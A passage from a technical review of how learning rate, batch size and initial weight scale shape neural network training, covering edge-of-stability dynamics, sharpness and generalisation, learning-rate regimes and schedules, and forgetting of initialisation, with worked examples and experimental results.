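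*Rod Flow* (2026) proposes an alternative to the central flow. It treats two successive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod and follows the rod's midpoint and length. Because the length has its own equation of motion, the model reproduces the overshoots when training first reaches the edge of stability, whereas the central flow averages them out. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) applied the model to Adam and found that it followed the individual steps accurately. *Edge Flow* (2026) also gives the size of the swings its own equation. In a convolutional network, Edge Flow and the central flow stayed closer to each other in weight space than either did to gradient descent.

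All these results are for full batches.

### Small batches remember the earlier learning rate

With SGD, sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, and the gap widens as the batches shrink. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different quantity that reaches the limit, which they call batch sharpness:

batch sharpness = E[ g_Bᵀ H_B g_B ] / E[ ‖g_B‖² ]

Here g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a random batch B, and E is the average over batches. The quantity measures the curvature of each batch's loss along the step computed from that batch.

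Full-batch sharpness can overstate the largest stable step size for SGD, as an example with one weight and two training examples shows. Suppose the loss on the first example does not depend on the weight, and the loss on the second has curvature 20. The full-batch sharpness is 10, so full-batch descent is stable up to η = 0.2. With one example per batch, only the second gives a nonzero gradient, so the batch sharpness is 20. At η = 0.15, each step on the second example multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − 0.15 × 20 = −2, while steps on the first leave it unchanged. SGD therefore diverges, even though the full-batch sharpness is below the limit of 2/η ≈ 13.3. SGD is stable only for η below 2/20 = 0.1.

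Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet on subsets of CIFAR-10. Batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there in all three, at several batch sizes and learning rates. When they raised the learning rate partway through training, the loss spiked, then batch sharpness settled at the new, lower limit and full-batch sharpness fell. When they lowered it, both measures rose again, but full-batch sharpness levelled off at a lower value than in a run that had used the smaller rate from the start.

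Two SGD runs with the same final learning rate and batch size ended at different full-batch sharpness because one had begun with larger steps, which is direct evidence of path dependence. The experiments covered only image classification, mostly with fixed learning rates and without momentum. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) has since extended the basic finding to SGD with both common forms of momentum.

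Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive the size of the gap between sharpness and 2/η. Let σ_g² be the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. Noise adds η²σ_g² to the average squared swing at each step. If the swings are to stay the same size, the dynamics must shrink them by as much, which requires a sharpness slightly below 2/η. Combining this with the balance between progressive sharpening and the push towards flatter regions gives

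gap ≈ ηβσ_g² / (4α)

where α is the rate of progressive sharpening and β is the squared length of the sharpness gradient, without its component along the sharpest direction. Smaller batches increase σ_g² and widen the gap. With a full batch the noise is zero and the gap closes.

Liao and colleagues report that the formula agrees well with measurements on three kinds of image classifier. If α and β were constants, the gap would shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the batch size, but Andreyev and Beneventano had found no such power law. The two findings are compatible if α and β also depend on the region that training has reached, but then the formula cannot predict a run's final sharpness without measurements from that run.

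### Does low sharpness improve test performance?

Larger learning rates lead to flatter regions in all of these experiments, but the evidence conflicts on whether that makes the resulting network better.

The oldest argument that flat minima do better on new data is based on simplicity. Small changes to the weights do little harm at a flat minimum, so the weights can be written down with fewer digits. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) traces this idea to work by Hinton and Zemel and by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in the 1990s. A shorter description suggests a simpler model, which should do better on new data. A second argument, which *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) calls the volume hypothesis, is that flat minima occupy more of weight space, so gradient descent is more likely to find them. If both arguments hold, they would explain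 why trained networks do well on new data.

*Flatness and Generalization* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that a large 2020 benchmark found strong correlations between flatness and test performance in most cases, and that algorithms designed to seek flat minima find good ones. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained a fully connected network on 512 handwritten digits and got the best test accuracy near the largest workable learning rate, well inside the catapult range. A Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 also did best in that range. In one version of that experiment, every run had the same total training time (learning rate times steps) before finishing at a common lower rate, so neither unfinished training nor different noise at the end explains the result.

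The same experiment on a plain convolutional network had a different result. The catapult made the minima flatter, but with equal training time, test accuracy was about the same at all learning rates up to the largest workable one and did not correlate with curvature. In the diagonal linear networks, larger full-batch steps lowered the sharpness but raised the test loss.

Sharpness varies along the curve uv = 1 while the function stays the same, but this rescaling argument does not refute the flatness hypothesis, because some measures of sharpness are unchanged by rescaling. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested such measures and found a clear positive correlation in restricted settings, such as ResNets on CIFAR-10 with one particular combination of image distortions. The correlation disappeared when all the models were compared together, and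 it was much weaker for vision transformers. These results are stronger evidence against the hypothesis than the rescaling argument, because they show the relation failing in networks people actually train.

Theoretical counterexamples also exist. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs convex problems in which flat minima perform badly on new data and sharp ones perform perfectly. These problems show that flatness alone does not ensure good generalization, but because they were designed to show this, they provide little evidence of how often such cases arise in practice.

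Correlations cannot settle whether low sharpness is the cause, because changing the learning rate affects many things besides sharpness. The nearest thing to a direct intervention is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient after moving the weights a short distance uphill. SAM often improves test accuracy. However, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) found that networks trained with SAM, weight decay or image distortions often ended in sharper minima than networks trained without them, and that the sharper minima could be more accurate, better calibrated and more robust. If SAM can help while sharpness goes up, its benefits do not show that flatness is the cause.

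## Image classifiers: what a large or small early learning rate leads to

Sharpness is a poor guide to which of two trained networks is better. Experiments on image classifiers instead vary the early learning rate and compare the networks' final accuracy on new images. The usual recipe starts at a rate of about 0.1 and lowers it later. Li, Wei and Ma (2020), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, compared starting rates of 0.1 and 0.01 by training a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs without data augmentation. Both runs divided the learning rate by five at epochs 60, 120 and 150. The run that started at 0.01 was ahead on both training and validation images until epoch 60, but it finished at 84.9% validation accuracy, compared with 90.4% for the run that started at 0.1.

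### The patch experiment

Li and colleagues suspected that the two runs learn different kinds of pattern first, and that the order affects the final network. To test this, they placed a 7×7-pixel patch that also identifies the class in the centre of many training images. All patches share one random pattern z. Each class i has its own small pattern ζᵢ, and its patches consist of z plus or minus a multiple of ζᵢ. Because both signs occur, no linear classifier can identify the class from the patch. But the patches vary so little that a neural network can easily memorise them.

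Of the 50,000 training images, 10,000 never carried a patch. Each time one of the other 40,000 came up, the input was the patch alone with probability 0.2 and the picture with the patch added otherwise. About 20% of the examples therefore showed only a picture, 16% only a patch and 64% both. Over 60 epochs, one run used a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 30 and then 0.004, and the other used 0.004 throughout. The table gives their accuracy on validation images without patches, along with results for networks trained without patches.

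| Training images | Large rate, then small | Small rate throughout |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000, no patches | 90% | 83% |
| With patches, as described | 87.6% | 69.9% |
| Only 10,000, no patches | 76% | 65% |

With patches in the training data, the small-rate run did little better than a network trained on a fifth of the pictures. It had apparently learned to recognise objects mostly from the images without a patch, and little from the pictures in the 64% of examples that combined a picture with a patch. The large-rate run came close to the accuracy achievable with the full data set. Validation accuracy during training fits this account, since the small-rate run classified patch-only images correctly almost at once, while the large-rate run did so only after its rate dropped at epoch 30.

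The small-rate run also trailed by 7 points without any patches, so the patches explain about 11 of the 18 points between the two runs. On validation images with patches, the runs scored 95.4% and 92.8%, so testing only on data like the training data would have missed most of the difference.

A third run suggests that the large rate helps because of the noise it adds to training. This run kept the rate at 0.004 but added random noise before every activation function, and reduced the noise after epoch 30. It reached 81.4% accuracy on clean images, which closed most of the gap between the small-rate and large-rate results.

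### Why the order of learning matters

Li and colleagues proved a version of this result for a two-layer ReLU network. Each example has two parts, both vectors of d numbers. The first part represents the picture. It is noisy, but a linear rule classifies it, and finding that rule takes many examples. The second part represents the patch. It is a multiple of one of three nearly identical vectors: z, which indicates class +1, or z − ζ or z + ζ, which indicate class −1. Of the N training examples, a fraction p contains only the picture part, a fraction q contains only the patch part, and the rest contain both.

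Training uses gradient descent with added Gaussian noise. The first schedule keeps a large rate until the training loss has fallen to just above q log 2, and then switches to a small one. Since log 2 is the loss of a guess that gives both classes equal odds, the switch comes when the network has learned the picture part but is still guessing on patch-only examples. The second schedule uses the small rate throughout. Both reach a low training loss, but their test errors differ:

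large rate, then small: at most of order pκ, up to a logarithmic factor

small rate throughout: at least of order p

where κ = √(d/N) is a small number.

To classify the patch part, the network needs neurons that respond to z + ζ but not to z. These vectors are so close together that the noise at a large learning rate keeps switching such neurons on and off, so the network cannot learn the patch part until the rate falls. Meanwhile, it learns the picture part from every example that has one. At a small rate, the network quickly memorises the patch part. The loss and gradient on examples with both parts then become small, so the network learns the picture part almost entirely from examples without a patch part.

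The theorem sets p = κ²/2, so d/2 training examples contain only the picture part. With d = 1,000 and κ = 0.1, that is 500 of 100,000 examples, too few to find a rule in 1,000 dimensions. The network therefore misclassifies a constant fraction of the picture-only test examples, which make up a fraction p of the test data.

The proof covers very wide networks with artificial noise and data designed by Li and colleagues. It shows that the order of learning can determine the test error. The patch experiment shows the same effect in a real network with an artificial shortcut. Neither measures how much of the ordinary gap between large and small early learning rates arises this way.

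*How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a related explanation based on pattern complexity. Its experiments used a data set with ten categories, where half of the examples contain simple patterns (10 per category) and half contain complex ones (100 per category). A WideResNet learned the simple patterns quickly at a large learning rate, and most of the gain after each drop in the rate came from the complex ones. On clean data, a small constant rate did about as well as the decaying schedule, so the large initial rate only saved time. Replacing a tenth of the data with noise caused the small-rate run to memorise the noise and do worse on the complex patterns, while the large initial rate limited this memorisation.

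You et al. looked for the same order in real images. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, lowered the rate twice, and tested the network from each of the three stages on other data sets, reusing its features unchanged. ImageNet accuracy rose from 54.0% to 69.3% and then to 75.9%. The last stage raised accuracy by about 2 points on general objects, birds and indoor scenes, against 6.6 points on ImageNet. On sketches it lowered accuracy slightly, from 64.6% to 64.2%. On all four data sets, the change in accuracy per point gained on ImageNet was less favourable in the last stage than in the stage before, as the account predicts if complex patterns are more specific to one data set. Except on sketches, the decline was small. On indoor scenes, for example, the gain per ImageNet point fell from 0.40 to 0.34 points. The test is indirect because it measures how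 well features transfer, not how complex they are.

### Three regimes of the early learning rate

These experiments compare one large rate with one small rate, but Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) varied the early rate over its whole range and examined where each value led, in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*

They first had to make sure that a fixed rate stays fixed in effect. Their ResNet-18 normalises the activations of its layers, so multiplying a layer's weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged and only the direction of the weight vector matters. If the weights double in length, the gradient halves, and a step with the same learning rate turns the weights through a quarter of the angle. The effective learning rate is therefore

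η / ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector, and it drifts as that length changes. Sadrtdinov and colleagues removed the parts of the network for which length does matter and, after every step, projected the weights back onto a sphere of fixed radius. A constant η then gives a constant effective rate. The values of η on this sphere are not comparable with the 0.1 of ordinary recipes.

The networks first trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at a fixed learning rate, a stage called pre-training. Each checkpoint was then either fine-tuned for 200 epochs at one of several small rates, all low enough to converge, or trained for a few more epochs at the pre-training rate, with the weights averaged. Three end points were compared for each pre-training rate: the network fine-tuned at the lowest rate, the one fine-tuned at the highest, and the average. Two networks fine-tuned from the same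 checkpoint start with the same weights and differ in learning rate, which is close to the comparison described in the first section.

They compared the end points by measuring the angle between the weight vectors and the barrier along the straight line between them, using classification error instead of loss for the barrier. They adopted the three regimes that Kodryan and colleagues introduced in 2022 and split the middle one in two.

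| Regime | During pre-training | Test accuracy of the end points | Barriers | Angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low rates) | Converges to a minimum | Higher for higher rates; fine-tuning at a similar or lower rate adds nothing | None, except after fine-tuning at a much higher rate | Small, with the same exception |
| 2A (just above regime 1) | Loss levels off above zero | Best of all, and the same for every fine-tuning rate | Almost none | Small between fine-tuned networks, larger to the average |
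| 2B (higher) | Loss levels off higher still | Falls as the rate rises and depends on the fine-tuning rate | Appear in training error, mostly absent in test error | Grow quickly |
| 3 (highest) | Accuracy stays at chance | Averaging is useless; fine-tuning at low rates still works | Near their maximum | Near 90°, as for unrelated weights |

The boundary between regimes 1 and 2A is the convergence threshold, the largest constant rate at which training can still fit the data. It depends on how long training lasts. Sadrtdinov and colleagues continued some runs near the boundary for up to 20,000 epochs, and training eventually converged at rates where 200 epochs had not been enough. The resulting minima were about as good as those reached by fine-tuning after pre-training at the same rate, but took far longer to reach. The number of epochs needed rose so steeply with the learning rate that the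 researchers expect training at the best pre-training rate, about 0.001 on the sphere, not to converge in a realistic time.

#### Low rates find minima that a higher rate abandons

A network at a minimum found in regime 1 stays there when the learning rate falls, but leaves when the rate rises by much. Fine-tuning at a rate far above the pre-training rate sent the network out of its minimum through a catapult, and it converged to another with better test accuracy. A high barrier and a wide angle separated the new minimum from the one that fine-tuning at a low rate had kept. The two-weight network also changed minima when the rate rose from 0.1 to 0.3, but here the two minima compute different functions and one is clearly worse. Even the better minimum was no improvement on training at the higher rate from the start, so the best strategy within regime 1 was to train throughout at the highest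 rate that converged.

#### Rates just above the threshold find a uniformly good basin

After pre-training in 2A, all fine-tuning rates led to the same high accuracy, even the smallest ones, which lead to poor minima from a random start. The solutions were close together, with no barrier between them. Sadrtdinov and colleagues interpret this region as a bowl. In their account, the network bounces between the walls during pre-training without descending, and fine-tuning or averaging then takes it to the bottom, where every point is good. The averaged networks lay further away than the fine-tuned ones because the checkpoints being averaged are themselves some distance apart. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a barrier sometimes separated the average from the fine-tuned networks.

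They measured barriers only between end points that share a pre-training run, so whether two different pre-training rates within 2A lead to the same basin remains open. The uniform quality suggests that the answer may not matter much for accuracy.

#### Higher rates scatter the results

In 2B, pre-training at an only somewhat higher rate lost the advantage if the rate then dropped straight to a small value. Two fine-tuning rates applied to the same checkpoint produced networks with different test accuracy, separated by a barrier in training error. There was no barrier in test error, but this is weak evidence that the networks share a basin, because one of them already had a high test error, which left little room for a rise between them.

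After pre-training in 2B, Sadrtdinov and colleagues lowered the rate to a value in 2A for 200 epochs before dropping it to the small rate. This extra step raised the final accuracy almost to the level reached after pre-training in 2A alone, so starting in 2B did little lasting harm as long as training then spent enough time in 2A. Most practical schedules lower the rate gradually and pass through 2A anyway, which is one reason the exact starting value often matters less than these experiments might suggest.

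In regime 3, pre-training resembles a random walk, and the network learns nothing useful from the images. Even so, fine-tuning at a low rate afterwards gave better networks than training at that rate from a standard random start. This is probably because the random walk leaves some groups of weights with much smaller norms than others. Those groups have a high effective learning rate, so they train with large steps even though the overall rate is small.

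Sharpness did not predict which of the fine-tuned networks were best. Sadrtdinov and colleagues compared the networks at equal training loss, measuring sharpness by the average size of the batch gradients. Among networks from the same checkpoint, flatter ones tended to have lower test error. This pattern did not hold across checkpoints, where networks with similar test error could differ in sharpness by almost a factor of two.

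### Which features a large rate favours

The regimes also differ in which features the network uses to classify. Sadrtdinov and colleagues built an artificial task to measure this. Each input has 32 coordinates, grouped into 16 pairs, and each pair is a feature that is enough on its own to determine the class. They trained a small three-layer network on 512 examples at each pre-training rate and repeated this 50 times with new data or new random choices. They then tested the networks on inputs in which only one of the 16 features carried information. Accuracy on each test measures how much the network relies on that feature.

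After pre-training at low rates, the network had learned all 16 features to a similar, rather low accuracy. Near the convergence threshold, one feature began to stand out. This specialisation was strongest in the 2A range, where test accuracy after fine-tuning also peaked, and it survived fine-tuning at a low rate. In the 2B range, the network used every feature less. However, the gain in test accuracy over the best low rates was slight, and here barriers appeared even in 2A.

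Real images don't come with a known list of features, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 test image into spatial-frequency components and tested the trained networks on each component alone. The lowest component is the constant background colour, low frequencies carry broad shapes, and higher ones carry finer detail. At low pre-training rates, ResNet-18 relied about equally on all the components, with a slight preference for background and low frequencies. In 2A it relied mostly on the middle frequencies, which other research links to good accuracy on new images, and fine-tuning strengthened this preference. A plain three-layer convolutional network showed a similar peak at the middle frequencies in 2A but no clear specialisation.

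This seems to contradict the view that networks trained at large rates learn easy patterns first. Middle frequencies are harder to use than a background colour, but the network trained at the large rate relied more on them. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conclude that a network trained at a large rate may rely more on complex features if those features predict the class better.

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "easy". For Li and colleagues, a pattern is easy to fit if a linear rule can classify it, so ordinary pictures count as easy and the patch as hard, although a network memorises the patch in a few epochs. For You and colleagues, a pattern is simple if its category has few variants. The frequency test uses neither definition. The artificial task cannot resolve the disagreement because its 16 features are equally difficult. The measurements also differ, since Li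 and colleagues tracked when the network learned each pattern, while Sadrtdinov and colleagues measured what the network used at the end of each stage.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. They trained networks on data in which a simple feature usually agrees with the label but a harder one always does. In one data set of coloured digits, for example, the colour matches the digit in 97.5% of the training images but carries no information in the test images. Networks trained with large learning rates relied more on the harder feature and had higher test accuracy than networks trained with small ones. The result held across several kinds of data, network and optimiser.

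As in the patch experiment, the small-rate network relied on a shortcut and failed when the shortcut was gone. The mechanisms must differ, though. Barsbey and colleagues trace the benefit of a large rate to examples in which the shortcut points to the wrong class. At a large learning rate the network misclassifies these with great confidence, and the resulting errors are important for unlearning the shortcut. The patch data has no such examples, because the patch always agrees with the label, so only the noise can have kept the large-rate network from using it. Together, the results count against a general rule that large rates favour whatever is simplest, and the patch experiment can be explained without such a rule.

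A preference for a few features can also hurt. Sadrtdinov and colleagues point out that the features most useful on the training data may be misleading on other data, and that some memorisation of rare examples can be useful.

### The moment of the rate drop

In *An Alternative View*, Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018) tested how the length of the large-rate phase affects the result. They trained small versions of two image classifiers, ResNet and DenseNet, at a learning rate of 0.1 for 300 epochs, then continued training from checkpoints saved at different epochs, each for 150 epochs at a smaller rate. Later checkpoints led to lower final training and validation loss, and to final weights further from the initial weights.

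They explain this by viewing SGD as descent on a smoothed loss. Let y be the point that an exact gradient step would have reached, and let ω be the noise in the batch gradient. On average, one step of SGD moves y to

y − η ∇ E[ f(y − ηω) ]

Here gradient descent follows the loss averaged over a neighbourhood whose width is proportional to the learning rate η, so a large η smooths out narrow valleys that a small η leaves in place.

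The loss f(x) = ½x² − 0.1 cos(10x), a bowl with ripples, illustrates the effect of the learning rate. Its best minimum is at 0, with worse ones at ±0.57 and hilltops at ±0.35. If the gradient noise has a standard deviation of 2.5, averaging over the noise at η = 0.1 shrinks the ripples to about 4% of their size, leaving only the minimum at 0. At η = 0.001 the ripples are almost unchanged. A run at 0.1 cannot get stuck in the worse minima, but the noise keeps it from settling, and its position scatters around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.6. If the rate then drops straight to 0.001, the run stays in whichever valley it occupies, which is one of the worse two more than half the time. A few thousand steps at 0.01 in between would bring nearly all runs to the centre. Gradual lowering may have helped the networks from 2B in a similar way.

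The checkpoint experiment doesn't isolate the effect of when the learning rate drops, because the later checkpoints had received more training in total. Distance from the initial weights also doesn't establish that the minima lie in different basins, and Kleinberg and colleagues didn't measure the barriers between them. In *Wide-minima Density Hypothesis and the Explore-Exploit Learning Rate Schedule*, Iyer, Thejas and colleagues (2021) removed the first problem by fixing total training at 200 epochs. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1 for a varying number of epochs and split the remaining epochs equally between 0.01 and 0.001.

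| Epochs at 0.1 | Test accuracy | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.34% | 0.0017 |
| 30 | 94.81% | 0.0017 |
| 60 | 95.01% | 0.0018 |
| 100 | 95.10% | 0.0021 |

The training loss at 0.1 stopped falling after about 50 epochs, but further training at that rate still raised the final accuracy a little. Training longer at a low rate did not make up for skipping the phase at 0.1, as 10,000 epochs at 0.001 gave only 93.9% accuracy. With 100 epochs at 0.1, shortening the time at the middle rate of 0.01 from 50 epochs to 10 lowered the accuracy from 95.10% to 94.78%.

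Iyer and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that wide minima are much rarer than narrow ones. A run at a large rate escapes narrow minima quickly but may have to pass through many before it reaches a wide one, so it is more likely to succeed if the phase at that rate is longer. As evidence, they report that sharpness fell as the phase at 0.1 grew longer. Sharpness would also fall if long training at a large rate moved the weights steadily towards flatter regions, without any search among separate minima, so this result fits both explanations.

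Comparing single runs can hide the effect of timing. Of 50 runs with 30 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, one reached 95.24%, above the average for runs with 100 epochs at that rate. The 30-epoch and 100-epoch averages differ by about twice the standard deviation across runs. If the results are normally distributed, a 30-epoch run would beat an independent 100-epoch run about 8% of the time.

You et al. objected to explaining the benefit through escape from bad minima. They argued that this explanation predicts equally good accuracy before and after a learning-rate drop, only with different probabilities, whereas accuracy in fact jumps after the drop. But in the theorem of Kleinberg et al., SGD hovers around its target at a distance that grows with the learning rate, so we would expect a plateau followed by a jump.

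The other objection comes from full-batch training, where You et al. found that when the learning rate was dropped made almost no difference to the final loss or accuracy. They took this as evidence against the older idea that lowering the rate merely stops oscillation. The result also fits the view, suggested by the noise experiments of Li et al., that the benefit of a large rate depends on batch noise. Cohen et al. later found that full-batch training can continue at the edge of stability, so the further claim by You et al. that it either converges smoothly or diverges does not hold in general.

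You et al. also tested dropping the learning rate as soon as the loss stops improving. On ImageNet, an automatic rule that does this shortened the training of ResNet-50 from 90 to 81 epochs and gave 75.9% accuracy instead of 75.8%. This conflicts only mildly with the gains that Iyer et al. found well after the plateau, because the rule removed just a tenth of the training.

### Ordinary training and transformers

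Sadrtdinov and colleagues repeated their main experiment without the sphere, on a standard ResNet-18 with momentum, weight decay and random distortions of the images. Regime 3 did not appear, because training became unstable at rates that high. The boundary between regimes 1 and 2 was also less clear, since the distortions made the data harder to fit and small rates no longer converged fully. The best networks still came from 2A and reached about 95% test accuracy, no worse than with a standard schedule. As before, the fine-tuning rate made little difference in 2A, and the middle frequencies mattered most. In 2B, the end points still drifted apart and barriers appeared between them. Results were similar on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

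Sadrtdinov and colleagues also trained a small vision transformer with Adam, for 500 epochs in each stage. The general trends held, although the advantage of 2A was less obvious. This network relied more on low frequencies, but only under the original division into bands. When they counted some of the low frequencies as middle ones, the middle band dominated here too.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues list three limitations. Their study is empirical, without supporting theory. It covers image and artificial data with a few architectures, so the findings may not carry over to other settings. Fixing the length of the weights removes only one of the symmetries that affect the step size. Rescaling between layers in ReLU networks, as in the two-weight network, may have similar effects, which they did not control for.

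In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) tested the effect of learning rate on language models, which, unlike the image classifiers, started from weights that were already good. They fine-tuned four pre-trained transformers, each with a billion parameters, on conversations that teach a model to act as an assistant. Each run used a constant learning rate after a warmup, and they compared the runs at the same training loss. Models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, which means they had forgotten more of what they learned in pre-training. Their internal activations had also turned further away from those of the original model.

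Most of this difference arose early in fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues explain it by looking along individual steps, where the change in the activations grows in proportion to the step size but the improvement in loss grows more slowly. For example, suppose a step of size s changes the activations by s units and lowers the loss by s − s²/4. A step of size 1 then lowers the loss by 0.75, and a step of size 0.5 lowers it by 0.44. The larger step changes the activations by 1.33 units per unit of improvement, and the smaller one by 1.14. A run with large steps therefore has to change the activations more to reach the same loss.

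They found the same behaviour in a diagonal linear network that started from "pre-trained" coefficients. Large steps erased the old features that the new task did not need, while small steps kept more of them and still fitted the new data. This is consistent with Even and colleagues' finding that larger steps reduced the influence of the starting weights. A large early rate is therefore useful when the starting weights are random but harmful when they contain features worth keeping.

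Rofin and colleagues attribute part of the forgetting during fine-tuning to the learning-rate decay at the end of pre-training, which lets the model move into sharper regions. A model that starts fine-tuning in a sharper region is closer to the stability limit and forgets more at the same learning rate.

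## When later training erases the early schedule

A poorly chosen initial learning rate does not always harm the final network. In experiments by Sadrtdinov and colleagues, image classifiers that began at too high a learning rate and then trained for 200 epochs at a more moderate rate did almost as well as the best classifiers. How much of an early difference survives depends on the optimiser, weight decay (which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step) and the size of the later steps.

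### How long the initial scale matters

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the random initial weights by one of 25 scales from 0.1 to 2.5, where 1 is a standard choice. They trained with every combination of scale, five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten seeds, for a total of 6,250 runs. Each run lasted 300 epochs with cosine decay from a learning rate of 0.001, a deliberately low value for SGD.

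The paper uses the term initialisation memory for the dependence of the final network on the initial scale. It measures this by averaging test accuracy over the seeds at each scale and taking the spread between the best and worst averages. With plain SGD and batches of 128, test accuracy fell from 85% at the smallest scale to below 59% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 points. Average training accuracy was at least 99.5% at every scale, so it did not reveal the difference. The spread was still about 26 points after 5,000 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.001, although this check used a single seed and five of the scales.

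Under the same conditions, Adam had a spread of 4.3 points, AdamW had 4.7, and Muon, an optimiser that normalises the update of each weight matrix, had 4.0. Adam ran without weight decay, so weight decay cannot explain its small spread. SGD also lost its dependence on the initial scale under a standard recipe of 200 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, a weight decay of 0.0005 and random image distortions. At batch size 128, it reached 94.2% from both the smallest and the largest scale, the only two scales at which Das and colleagues tested that recipe.

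Raising the learning rate of plain SGD by itself narrows the spread in test accuracy across scales, especially with small batches. At batch size 16 the spread was 22.8 points at a rate of 0.001, 9.7 at 0.01 and 4.5 at 0.1. The spread at 0.1 was smaller partly because the best results got worse. Those runs reached only about 91% training accuracy and between 77% and 82% test accuracy, while a run at 0.001 from the smallest scale reached 88% test accuracy. Adding weight decay avoided this problem. With a rate of 0.01 and a decay coefficient of 0.001, test accuracy was between 90.3% and 90.7% at every scale.

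In deeper networks, part of the spread comes from unfinished training. ResNet-56 had a spread of 24.2 points at batch size 128, but it fitted only 61% of the training images when started from the largest scale.

### Three cumulative clocks

Epochs are a poor unit for how much of the start remains, since 5,000 epochs at a low rate achieved less than 300 at a higher one. Das and colleagues propose sums over the training steps instead, which they call clocks. The sums come from the quantity u² − v² in the two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)², which gradient flow keeps constant. Three things can change it, each at its own pace:

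- Finite steps with noisy batches change it by an amount proportional to η² at each step, and the part due to batch noise is also proportional to 1/b, where b is the batch size. The clock is (1/b) Σ η².
- Weight decay with coefficient λ multiplies both weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, so over a run it shrinks u² − v² by a factor of about exp(−2λ Σ η). The clock is λ Σ η.
- Adam rescales the gradient of each weight separately, which changes the quantity in proportion to η. The clock is Σ η.

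At the point (3, 0.1) the conserved quantity is 8.99. A gradient descent step with η = 0.1 changes it by 0.04. Adam's first step moves both weights by 0.1, to (3.1, 0.2), and increases the quantity by 0.58. Σ η therefore measures how far Adam can move the quantity, but not how much closer two different starts come. In the ResNet-9 runs, though, Adam brought the weights to a similar overall size from every initial scale, while the final size under low-rate SGD still depended on the initial one.

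Das and colleagues prove these rates for linear networks and use them only as a guide for ResNets. The guide works fairly well for plain SGD. The table lists the first clock and the spread, sorted by the clock. The clock values are based on a constant learning rate, as in Das and colleagues' estimates. This makes the values about 2.7 times too large for the 300-epoch runs with cosine decay.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | (1/b) Σ η² | Spread (points) |
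|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The fall in spread closely tracks the clock. Batches of 16 at a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128 at 0.1 have similar clocks and similar spreads, although the first run takes eight times as many steps. Several rows use a single seed, so small differences between rows mean little.

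Weight decay alone multiplies the weights by exp(−λ Σ η), so removing a 25-fold difference in scale takes a weight-decay clock (λ Σ η) of ln 25, or about 3.2. At batch size 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, a decay coefficient of 0.001 gives a clock of 0.94, and the remaining spread was 17.4 points. A coefficient of 0.005 gives a clock of 4.7, and the remaining spread was 0.9 points. Allowing for the cosine decay of the learning rate halves both clocks, which puts the second below 3.2, so the agreement is rough.

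Two schedules can match on two of the clocks and differ on the third. For example, two runs could each last 26,000 steps with a batch size of 16, one using a learning rate of 0.01 throughout and the other using 0.16 for the first 1,000 steps and 0.004 for the remaining 25,000.

| Schedule | Σ η | Σ η² | (1/b) Σ η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 260 | 2.6 | 0.16 |
| 0.16, then 0.004 | 160 + 100 = 260 | 25.6 + 0.4 = 26 | 1.6 |

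Gradient flow would take both runs to the same point, and with equal weight decay the runs match on the second and third clocks. The first clock, Σ η², is ten times larger for the second schedule, which should therefore erase more of the initial scale. But nearly all of that total comes from the first 1,000 steps. The remaining 25,000 add only 0.4, too little to erase much of what the large steps did to the weights. If the large steps came last, the totals would be the same, but 25.6 would accumulate after the small steps and could erase their effects. Only the clock time after an early difference counts toward erasing it.

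Das and colleagues vary the scale of the initial weights but never compare two schedules from the same initialization, so applying the clocks to schedules is an inference from their results.

### Effective and intrinsic learning rate

The inference is more plausible for networks that normalise their activations, such as ResNet-9. As the previous section explained, the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖², is what matters in these networks. Without weight decay, making the initial weights 25 times as large has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 625. The sweep over initial scales is therefore largely a sweep over effective learning rates. The match is not exact, because Das and colleagues did not rescale the biases and the output layer has no normalisation after it.

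Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, work out how the effective rate evolves when SGD also uses weight decay:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

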